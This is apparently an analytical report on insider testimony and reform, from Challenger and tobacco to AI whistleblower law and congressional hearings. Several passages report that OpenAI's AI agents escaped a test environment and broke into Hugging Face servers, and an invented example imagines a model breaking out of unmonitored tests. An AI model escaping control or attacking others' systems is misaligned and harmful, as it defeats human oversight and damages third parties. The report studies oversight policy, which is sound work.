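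The dates fit only part of Waxman's account. Mississippi sued 39 days after the executives testified and 25 days after DeNoble and Mele did. Moore's legal theory was new and he needed private lawyers to pay for the case, so he probably began work on it before the executives testified. The FDA's investigation fits Waxman's account better, since a request to testify before Congress prompted Kessler to open it formally. But he did so two months before DeNoble spoke in public.

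In the passage Light quotes, Waxman credits the executives' appearance and the release of internal documents. He doesn't mention DeNoble or Mele. A hearing can therefore have a large effect even if its insider witnesses contribute little to it.

The effect of testimony is clearest in the first days of the Challenger inquiry. Rogers intervened in NASA's internal investigation only five days after McDonald spoke up, and the timing is hard to explain without McDonald's testimony.

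### What would have come out anyway?

The joint's flaws would have become public even without the testimony. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that information about them was "widely available" before the accident and had reached every level of shuttle management. It also found that engineers at NASA and Thiokol recognized the problem early enough to build new joints, but that NASA chose a 27-month program of fixes and kept flying.

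The argument on the night before the launch would probably have become public too, perhaps some weeks later. Mulloy had already mentioned the teleconference, NASA had Thiokol's faxed charts, and the commissioners were asking how cold affects rubber. On the day of the accident, the House committee had promised its own investigation, and it went on to hear 60 witnesses.

However, the charts could not show how Thiokol changed its mind. Mason described an ordinary reassessment of the data, and without Boisjoly's and McDonald's testimony the commissioners would have had less reason to doubt him. They might still have written that communication was poor, but they would have had a much weaker basis for finding that Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers to please a customer.

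The effect of DeNoble's testimony is easier to estimate. Congress already had his lever-pressing study, and the FDA had other evidence that companies controlled nicotine levels. He mainly helped Kessler's staff with the question of intent, which the Supreme Court did not decide. Without his testimony, the FDA would probably still have issued its rule and lost it in court.

Wigand's effect is the hardest to judge, because the companies settled the states' cases before any verdict, based on how they expected judges and juries to rule. The states already had the papers that Merrell Williams took, and Minnesota obtained millions more pages without Wigand's help. But Liggett settled with its first five states about two months after the Wall Street Journal published Wigand's deposition. LeBow's fear of bankruptcy and his takeover plans are enough to explain that decision, though Wigand may have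 made a loss in court look more likely.

### Documents that needed no witness

Wigand was much easier to attack than a 1963 memo calling nicotine addictive, because he had a severance dispute with his former employer and lawyers could try to get him to contradict himself under cross-examination. Even DeNoble, a much less exposed witness, was more convincing when the government's lawyers could present company records alongside his recollections. Documents also explain why a company would settle before trial, since it can hope that jurors will dislike a witness but can do little to discredit its own research director's handwritten notes.

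But the released files helped only plaintiffs whose claims could survive in court. The union health plans lost in 1999, although their lawyers could use the same files as the states.

The distinction between documents and witnesses is also a little artificial, because Boisjoly and DeNoble wrote some of the most important documents themselves. DeNoble's study survived outside Philip Morris because he had sent out a copy. Insiders deserve some of the credit for the documents because they wrote or copied some of them years before anyone called them to testify.

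### Disasters and costs

The Challenger reforms took four months to become an order, while the tobacco reforms took years. This is probably because seven people had died on television and NASA could not resume flights until it had acted.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, by the political scientist Jordan Tama. He argues that a crisis, which he defines as a disaster or a government scandal, makes the existing policy unpopular before officials have agreed on a new one. A commission can then give them a proposal to agree on. Tama tested this on all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006, comparing those created after a crisis with those created to promote a policy in quieter times.

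*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of expert reviews with a reply by Tama, describes how Tama measured the influence of commissions. He checked whether the government had adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one to five. The median score was 2.95. The commission on the September 11 attacks scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 panel on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

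After controlling for other factors, Tama found that commissions had more influence when they followed a crisis, when the executive branch rather than Congress created them, and when they had a narrow task. The Rogers Commission had all three advantages, so even before McDonald said anything, Tama's theory would have predicted reform. The history of the new joint also fits his finding that most commission recommendations are ideas somebody has already proposed.

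Tama's interviews sometimes provide direct evidence of what caused a policy change. After a commission on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President Bush reorganized parts of the FBI and the Justice Department. A senior FBI official, who acknowledged that the bureau had opposed the change, told Tama it happened because of the commission. Similar interviews with tobacco executives about why they settled would be better evidence of Wigand's influence than the order of events is.

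Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, doubted the ratings. Interviews per commission ranged from two to 20, with a median of six. An intelligence commission on which Johnson had worked scored 2.78, while a terrorism commission scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next year and a half. Tama replied that officials could consider quiet influence that a count of adopted proposals would miss. Both points seem fair, and small differences between scores probably mean little.

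A bigger limitation for Challenger is that Tama counted a reform as a success if it was adopted, even if it was carried out badly or didn't last. NASA's new safety office would have counted as a success in 1986, but the Columbia investigators later found that it had never had the independence it needed. Tama expects his findings to apply to domestic policy too, but he didn't test them there.

A disaster doesn't guarantee reform either. Light put the investigations of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and of Columbia in his lowest category, "little or no" impact. These scores are his own judgment, and other scholars might score the investigations higher, but Columbia killed as many people as Challenger and its commission found serious faults.

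For tobacco, the explanation has to rely on a cost, Mississippi's $100 million annual bill, rather than a sudden event. The bill started to matter when Moore found a way for the state to sue over it. Smoking had been killing people for decades, and packs had carried warnings since 1966, so the deaths can't explain why policy changed in the 1990s.

### Who had money or power at stake

The events of 1995 are a rough test of how much the effect of testimony depends on who holds power. The evidence against Philip Morris kept growing that year, but the House investigation had stopped when Waxman lost his chairmanship. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, when Waxman chaired the full committee and his party controlled both chambers and the presidency. The testimony was 15 years old by then, and the main change since had been in who could pass a bill.

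In Light's statistics, the best predictor of an investigation's impact was durability, meaning that its findings stayed relevant long enough for somebody to act on them. Of the highly durable investigations, 43 percent had a great deal of impact, and none of the least durable did. The result is partly circular, because an investigation that leads to lasting reform will look durable afterward. Still, it fits Waxman's work on tobacco fairly well.

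The incentives behind the state lawsuits were even stronger. Moore wanted the state's money back, and his private lawyers would be paid only if he got it. That kept them going through years of the kind of expensive litigation that had made the Cipollone family's law firm quit. McDonald's position inside Thiokol had not improved when the commissioners sympathized with him, but it did after a congressman threatened the company's NASA contracts.

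Political power alone was not enough to change tobacco policy. In 1998 John McCain and most of the Senate wanted a tobacco bill but couldn't get the 60 votes they needed. The FDA had a determined commissioner and a large body of evidence, but the Supreme Court ruled that existing law didn't let the agency regulate tobacco. The states needed evidence damaging enough to make four large companies negotiate.

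Light and Tama also disagree about which body to put in charge. Light found that investigations led by Congress tended to have more impact, while Tama found that commissions created by the executive did better than those created by Congress. They were comparing different things, since Light also included committee hearings and domestic policy. Brookings' *How the House should investigate the Trump administration* reports that, even on Light's list, only ten of the 31 House investigations had at least moderate impact.

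On balance, the Challenger disaster was the main cause of the shuttle reforms, and a change in who held power was the main cause of the 2009 tobacco law. The tobacco settlement needed both the companies' files and plaintiffs who could afford to use them. Testimony mattered less than these factors in each case, though it came closest to being essential to the Rogers Commission's findings about Thiokol.

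### Three engineers who resigned in 1976

Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor were well-qualified engineers, but their testimony to Congress did not follow a disaster on the scale of Challenger. They resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in California on 2 February 1976 to campaign for a state ballot measure against new reactors, and TIME's *The San Jose Three* reported that they offered no new arguments for their change of mind. Later that month they testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, asked its expert advisers whether the engineers had raised any safety issue that was new to the advisers or given any reason to change the rules. The advisers set up five working groups. At one meeting, recorded in the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Working Group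 No. 4* (1976), a GE manager said the critics had not found "a single new issue." His colleague conceded that inspectors had found cracks in a water-distribution part at six of 20 plants, but said GE had already tested a repair. Two NRC employees also read a critical internal GE study, the Reed Report, at the company's offices, and according to the NRC they found no new safety concerns in it. The agency re-examined the study in 1987. The testimony led to several reviews, but it did not clearly lead to a new federal rule.

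Even if GE was right that the problems were familiar, whether an insider has said anything new is a poor test of whether a known danger is acceptable. Boisjoly would have told NASA nothing new in 1985 either, because it already knew that hot gas was damaging the O-rings and had classed the joint as critical. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that almost 97 percent of the NRC's reviewers thought plant designs were at least adequate, but a large majority thought that some important safety items were going unreviewed or that they had too little time.

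### How far do three successes go?

The three cases show that an insider's evidence can contribute to a binding reform, and the Challenger transcripts show in some detail how. They can't show how often this happens, because all three are famous partly for ending in reform. Even Light's list, which leaves out thousands of minor inquiries, contains 60 investigations with less than a fair amount of impact.

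Two of the three cases, the Waxman hearings and the state lawsuits, are also not independent of each other. They concerned the same companies in the same years and drew on some of the same documents, and each made the other more newsworthy. That leaves only two industries for comparing four explanations, and in both, several of the explanations were true at once.

Light and Tama have larger samples, but their work can't settle the question either. Light's measures include an investigation's length, visibility and party control, and Tama's main tests concern crises, who created a commission and how broad its task was. Neither set out to compare inquiries with and without an insider witness. To do so, a researcher would need to list insiders who testified, including those whose testimony led nowhere, and then check what each official body did next.

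## Can a secrecy agreement or the fear of dismissal still keep an AI insider from testifying?

A list of insiders who testified leaves out those who kept quiet because of a secrecy agreement or fear of losing their job. In the United States, a secrecy agreement generally can't stop an AI insider from answering a valid subpoena, but it can make testifying voluntarily risky. The law offers less protection against dismissal, because most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

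### What a contract can forbid

US judges generally refuse to enforce a private promise to withhold evidence from a court or a congressional committee, because otherwise two parties could agree to hide almost anything. An AI company can still argue that a subpoena is invalid or ask a judge to seal the testimony. Even a valid subpoena may not end the dispute, as Jeffrey Wigand's contempt fight in Kentucky showed.

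An insider who testifies voluntarily is in a weaker legal position than one who is subpoenaed. The secrecy agreement still formally applies, and the company can sue afterward. A judge might refuse to enforce the agreement because the public has an interest in what Congress learns, but the witness has to testify before knowing how a judge would rule. Committees therefore sometimes issue a "friendly" subpoena to a witness who already wants to talk. This requires a willing committee chair, so an insider whose only allies are in the minority party can't count on getting one.

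Reports to a regulator have the clearest protection, at least when the regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Since 2011 its Rule 21F-17 has barred anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a secrecy agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards.

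A 2016 federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets to government officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither rule helps much when the problem is a dangerous but lawful experiment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that insiders had to guess whether their concern was enough of a financial issue for the SEC to cover, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024). Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, told the senators that she had to work out for herself when whistleblowing would break her secrecy agreement.

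### Leaked papers and the people who leak them

Congress has much stronger protection than its sources. Some of the Brown & Williamson papers that Merrell Williams took reached Henry Waxman and Ron Wyden. The company subpoenaed both congressmen to get the papers back. A federal judge threw out the subpoenas in 1994, and an appeals court agreed in 1995.

The judges relied on the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from having to answer in court for their legislative work. The clause covered the congressmen because they were using the papers for an investigation, even though Williams had probably taken them unlawfully. Williams had no such immunity, so the company could keep suing him. If an employee of an AI company sent internal files to a committee today, the committee could likewise keep and use them while the company sued the employee for taking them.

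### Wynn-Williams testifies under an arbitration order

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director at Facebook until 2017, signed a non-disparagement clause when she left. In March 2025 she published a critical memoir. Facebook's owner, Meta, went to a private arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company.

On 9 April she testified anyway, to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. She accused Meta of working with the Chinese government on censorship tools and of misleading Congress about it. Meta called her testimony false. Hawley said the company was threatening to make her pay $50,000 for every breach of her agreement.

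Meta did not stop Wynn-Williams from testifying, but the order still kept her from promoting her own book. No judge ruled on whether a non-disparagement clause could ever apply to a voluntary appearance before Congress. The episode therefore gives the next witness some reassurance, as Philip Morris's release of DeNoble and Mele did in 1994, but no right she can rely on. Wynn-Williams also had a published book and a subcommittee chairman's support, and a junior engineer might have neither.

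### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI discouraged criticism by asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused to sign in 2024, risking nearly $2 million.

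After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI backed down and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo, who later testified to legislators in 2026, had been willing to lose the money. It is hard to know how many of his colleagues signed to keep their equity, since the agreements discouraged them from complaining.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the letter called for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

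Other insiders took the contracts to the SEC. On 1 August, Charles Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that whistleblowers had accused the company of using "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements. He was worried that the agreements were stopping employees from making legally protected reports to regulators. A week later Warren and Trahan (2024), two Massachusetts Democrats, asked Altman about the company's whistleblower protections.

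The complaint was a clever use of Rule 21F-17, because the SEC could act on the wording of a contract without deciding whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. For the same reason, a successful complaint would remove an obstacle for future witnesses but wouldn't address the danger they wanted to describe.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

Better exit terms did not help employees who wanted to stay. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

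OpenAI first said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company later spoke of a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). It did not publicly explain what each person had done.

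The three researchers each gave a different account. Korbak said a manager told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, explains that she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it. It says that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

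Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models easy to monitor. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing material outside OpenAI, kept his managers informed and believed senior people supported the work. All three denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about a new type of model that might be harder to monitor. They argued that the story had hurt their efforts.

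More details came out later in October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The company has a fair reason to ask questions about disappearing messages, since nobody can check afterward what they contained. But plenty of people use them out of habit, and their use doesn't show that anyone shared a secret.

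Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing work that their managers had approved, particularly if, as they wrote, OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. The public evidence doesn't show whether the company was punishing them for their views. OpenAI could make its case more convincing by naming the rules it thinks they broke.

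The firings could discourage other employees whatever the reason for them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers were now afraid to speak, but they have an obvious interest in saying so and offered no survey or count. They also noted that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development, so many employees had been willing to take a public position before October. But an employee who can't tell which conversations might get her fired has good reason to avoid the riskiest ones, which probably include those with outside investigators.

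An earlier case shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Suspicious timing is evidence of retaliation, but companies also fire people for ordinary reasons, and someone who raised a safety concern may also have committed misconduct.

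### Twenty House Democrats ask for answers

On 29 October, Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firings. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what each had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who shared safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight existed.

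The letter had 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have sent one privately.

In August, Casar had already led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses. OpenAI replied on 31 August without the logs the members had requested, and Casar called the response "insufficient," according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). In their October letter, the lawmakers also objected that the reply had left out warnings from OpenAI employees, Constantin notes. The New York Times had reported that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in, and were told that testing had to move fast so models could ship on time.

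Those two employees would be obvious witnesses for a hearing, but the 20 members who signed the letter can't subpoena them.

### Which law would protect them?

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. In the private sector, protection usually depends on the type of wrongdoing. A company may be committing a federal crime if it retaliates against someone for giving police truthful information about a federal crime. But as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that protection doesn't cover reports to Congress.

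California filled part of the gap in September 2025 with SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models. Grassley and five other senators from both parties had introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in Congress in May 2025. Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposal before passing it.

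The European Union's general whistleblower directive dates from 2019, and each member country had to write it into its own law. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. Such reports can reach the European Commission, which gained the power on the same date to order a general-purpose AI model off the EU market, according to The Next Web (2026).

| | SB 53 and related California law | Federal bill | EU rules |
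|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff responsible for serious safety incidents; other employees if they report a violation of law | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, and relatives who could suffer at work |
| What they can report | Danger from a "catastrophic risk," or a violation of law | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Violations of the AI Act and certain other EU laws |
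| To whom | State attorney general, a federal authority, or company staff who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, or company staff who can act | The company or a public authority; the public in some cases |
| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, legal fees and an early injunction; penalty of up to $10,000 | Job back, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Compensation and temporary relief, with details left to each country |

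All three would override a secrecy agreement for the reports they protect. The version of SB 53 that the California Legislature passed bars a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents such a report. Under the federal bill, no contract could waive an insider's rights, and a company couldn't force the dispute into arbitration first. That would help an insider fired after testifying. It might do less for someone in Wynn-Williams's position, because the bill deals mainly with retaliation at work and doesn't explicitly ban discouraging people from speaking. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add such a ban, modeled on the SEC's rule.

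California's rules and the federal bill also make retaliation easier to prove. In California, an employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case goes on, and must consider whether the firing would frighten other employees. The federal bill sets a similar burden of proof but doesn't include a comparable provision for an early order.

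Korbak, Balesni and Wang would still have trouble using either set of rules if OpenAI fired them for conversations with METR or Redwood, because neither is a regulator, a congressional committee or an OpenAI manager. They could have a stronger case if they showed that OpenAI had really fired them for something they told a supervisor. The failure to cover conversations with private evaluators is a serious omission, since AI companies rely on those evaluators for much of their outside scrutiny.

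### Does SB 53 cover too few people?

The main criticism of SB 53 concerns its definition of a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Only these employees can report a catastrophic risk when no law is being broken. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a judge could read the definition broadly enough to include anyone working on information security, or so narrowly that it covers only part of the safety team. An engineer who notices a problem outside her job would have to guess which reading a judge would adopt.

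Contractors don't qualify for protection, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but late amendments removed them and cut the maximum penalty for developers from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the amendments for weakening the safeguards.

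Defenders of the limit can answer that reports of catastrophic risk will be better informed if they come from the people responsible for safety, and LawAI accepts this as an advantage. The limit also matters less than it seems, because any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they can't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A salesperson who learned that the company was ignoring its framework could report that to the attorney general without being a covered employee.

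The defense works for broken promises but is weaker for dangers the company never promised to prevent. Experience with financial whistleblowers also suggests that a narrow definition can do a lot of damage. Under a 2002 law on corporate fraud, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress widened the law in 2010. California could have kept contractors in the law and let the attorney general discard badly informed reports, which seems better than denying protection to the people who make them.

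The threshold for harm is another obstacle. A catastrophic risk has to involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also has to come from help with a mass-casualty weapon, from a model committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or from a model escaping control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, can cover a danger to one person.

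Large developers also have to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the employee then gets monthly updates, and officers and directors get quarterly reports, except any whom the employee has accused. But if only a few people know about a problem, a manager may still be able to work out who reported it, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify that person.

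### One evaluator under each set of rules

The answer depends heavily on the details, as an invented example shows. An evaluator at a California developer tests whether unreleased models can hack into other computers. She thinks the newest model could break out of the test environment, and that nobody is watching it at night. Her manager says the tests have to finish before the launch. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and she knows of no law against testing this way.

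Existing federal law gives the insider little help. If the company had told investors that its testing was secure, she could report that claim to the SEC, and her contract couldn't stop her. Otherwise she would have to rely on a judge's sympathy or a committee's subpoena.

SB 53 is more useful. Evaluating dangerous models is probably enough to make her a covered employee. She could go to the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe an escaped model posed a specific and substantial danger on the scale the law requires. She might find it hard to defend an estimate of $1 billion in damage, so she would do better to read the company's safety framework first. If it promised continuous monitoring, the unwatched tests could violate SB 53, and she wouldn't have to estimate the damage.

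She might also be wrong to think the testing is legal. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards violates state laws on business practices and public nuisance. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation, so she could point out that the Attorney General shares her belief, even if no judge has accepted it yet.

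The legal protections for testifying are more complicated than those for reporting. California's general law protects an employee who gives information to a public body holding a hearing, but only if she thinks it reveals a violation of law. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law, including reports to a "federal authority," but that term may not cover members of Congress.

The federal bill would clearly let her go to any member of Congress and testify in a congressional investigation, and she wouldn't need to predict 50 casualties. But she would have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. They think those words could ruin her case, because the company could point to almost any response, such as one extra alarm, and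 call it appropriate.

To be protected in the EU, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company was violating the AI Act or another listed law. The act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so careless testing could itself be a violation. But the act generally doesn't cover research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it might not apply to this model until its release. If the violation posed an imminent danger to the public, EU law would also protect her for going to a newspaper, which SB 53 and the federal bill would not. The EU protections would be of little use to her if she lived and worked only in California.

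If she works for an outside organization like METR, SB 53's special protections no longer apply to her, even if she sees the same test. The federal bill would protect her from her own employer, but probably not from the developer whose model she was testing. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill's protection to anyone with access to a nonpublic model under a written agreement. Reinstatement and back pay might still be the wrong remedies, because the developer can retaliate by cutting off her organization's access to its models, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared OpenAI might do to METR.

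## What have legislative hearings done with the testimony of AI insiders?

Legislative hearings have put AI insiders' warnings on the public record and drawn attention to several safety bills. But Congress had passed none of those bills when it broke for the November 2026 election, and some of the best-known ones predated the warnings.

### Four witnesses in September 2024

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard sworn testimony from four people who had worked inside AI companies or overseen one. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, presided, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024).

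William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI studying how to keep advanced AI under control before resigning that February. Margaret Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, until 2023. Helen Toner was not strictly an insider, since she had served on OpenAI's board rather than its staff, but she had shared responsibility for overseeing Sam Altman.

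Saunders gave the most serious first-hand evidence. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, Saunders said that for long periods, weak security would have let him or hundreds of colleagues steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said the company often promised customers a release date before working out how much safety work it could fit in. The senators had only his word for both claims, which access logs and launch schedules could confirm or disprove.

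Toner's main example was a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve new products. Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of people in India without the safety board's approval, a failure that Toner noted journalists had already reported. Her other example, the rushed launch of a voice assistant, happened after she had left OpenAI's board, so she was relaying what people inside the company had said.

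Toner also told the senators she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and Blumenthal said he respected those limits. In 1994, pressure at Waxman's hearing had led Philip Morris to lift a similar restriction on DeNoble and Mele. Nobody from OpenAI testified at the 2024 hearing, so the senators couldn't press the company in the same way.

Hawley tried to check one of Altman's promises. Altman had told the subcommittee that OpenAI carried out "extensive testing" and brought in outside experts before releasing any new system. Hawley read the statement to Toner and asked if it was accurate. She said the company could accurately be described that way, but that what mattered was how much testing was enough and who decided. Her honest answer gave Hawley little to use, because a promise as loose as Altman's is very hard to prove false.

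Mitchell and Harris both said that people who worked on safety struggled to get promoted because they couldn't point to the disasters they had prevented. Harris recalled an acquaintance at Facebook who avoided safety teams for this reason. The two witnesses came from different companies, so a general pattern is a more likely explanation than one bad manager.

### What they expected and what they wanted

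The witnesses agreed much less about the future than about the companies.

| Witness | Forecast | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders | At least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years | Outside testing before and after release, an independent oversight body, a government contact for insiders |
| Toner | Didn't know how soon; some people in the industry expected human-level AI in one to three years | Transparency rules, outside audits, whistleblower protection, clearer liability |
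| Mitchell | Didn't know what "human-level" meant and distrusted the goal | Research funding, documentation of data and models, clear guidance for whistleblowers |
| Harris | Thought the date might not matter much to senators | Licensing, liability, labels on AI-made content |

The first-hand evidence doesn't show that the forecasts are right. Poor security at OpenAI suggests that the company might fail to protect a dangerous model, but not that anyone will build one by 2027. Saunders's three years aren't up yet, and his 10 percent forecast wouldn't be disproved if nothing happened. One of his specific worries, that AI systems would carry out cyberattacks on their own, seemed more plausible by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she testified.

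Harris offered a way around the disagreement. He worried mostly about bias, fake election videos and harm to children, but at conferences he had found that researchers who feared AI would wipe out humanity wanted almost the same laws as he did. Senators could therefore support outside testing or liability without deciding who was right about extinction. Some proposals, such as halting AI development, would still require them to take the extreme risks seriously.

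### What did the senators do next?

Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a framework before any of the four witnesses testified. It would have required licenses for high-risk AI development and labels on AI-made content, created an independent oversight body, and held companies liable for harm. The witnesses mostly praised it. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) calls its oversight body and transparency rules important steps. Blumenthal said he hoped to have the text of a bill very shortly.

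The two senators introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, a year after the hearing. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a program to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents," according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Those incidents include a loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market.

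The testing program resembles what Saunders requested, but his testimony can't be the origin of the idea, because the senators had already proposed an expert oversight body. His testimony may have strengthened their case or influenced the details.

Whistleblower protection is where the hearing and a later bill match most closely. Saunders, Toner and Mitchell all wanted stronger protection, and Saunders said it should cover dangers that broke no law. Eight months later, Grassley's bill proposed some of these changes. But Saunders and the other signers of the June 2024 open letter had already made the same complaint, so the hearing was at most one of several influences.

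The hearing's effect on the senators themselves is harder to rule out. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses that ordinary Americans didn't understand them and that he often didn't either. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked mainly about journalism and faked election ads. By September 2026, Kennedy was sponsoring a bill for an AI "kill switch," and Klobuchar was negotiating over catastrophic risks. Much had happened in AI in between, so the hearing may have had little to do with these changes.

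### Coxon resigns from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had worked on training new models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months, and he gave up his equity to do so. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Two colleagues still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. Marks wrote that human extinction could come "in the next few years."

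Toner had told the Senate much the same thing two years earlier. She said many people inside the leading companies thought human-level AI could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction." But she was an outsider by then, describing other people's views. In 2026 current employees made the claim under their own names, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' computers. Either difference could explain why Congress reacted so much more strongly, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

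Coxon's post was quite limited as evidence. He and his colleagues were reliable witnesses to what they and their coworkers believed, but they didn't reveal a particular accident, document or broken promise, and their beliefs could be wrong. Anthropic also attracts researchers who worry about extinction, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than it would be at a company that hired people at random. Still, legislators have good reason to take an interest when the people making a product think it might kill everyone.

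Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said he and Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a temporary, bipartisan select committee.

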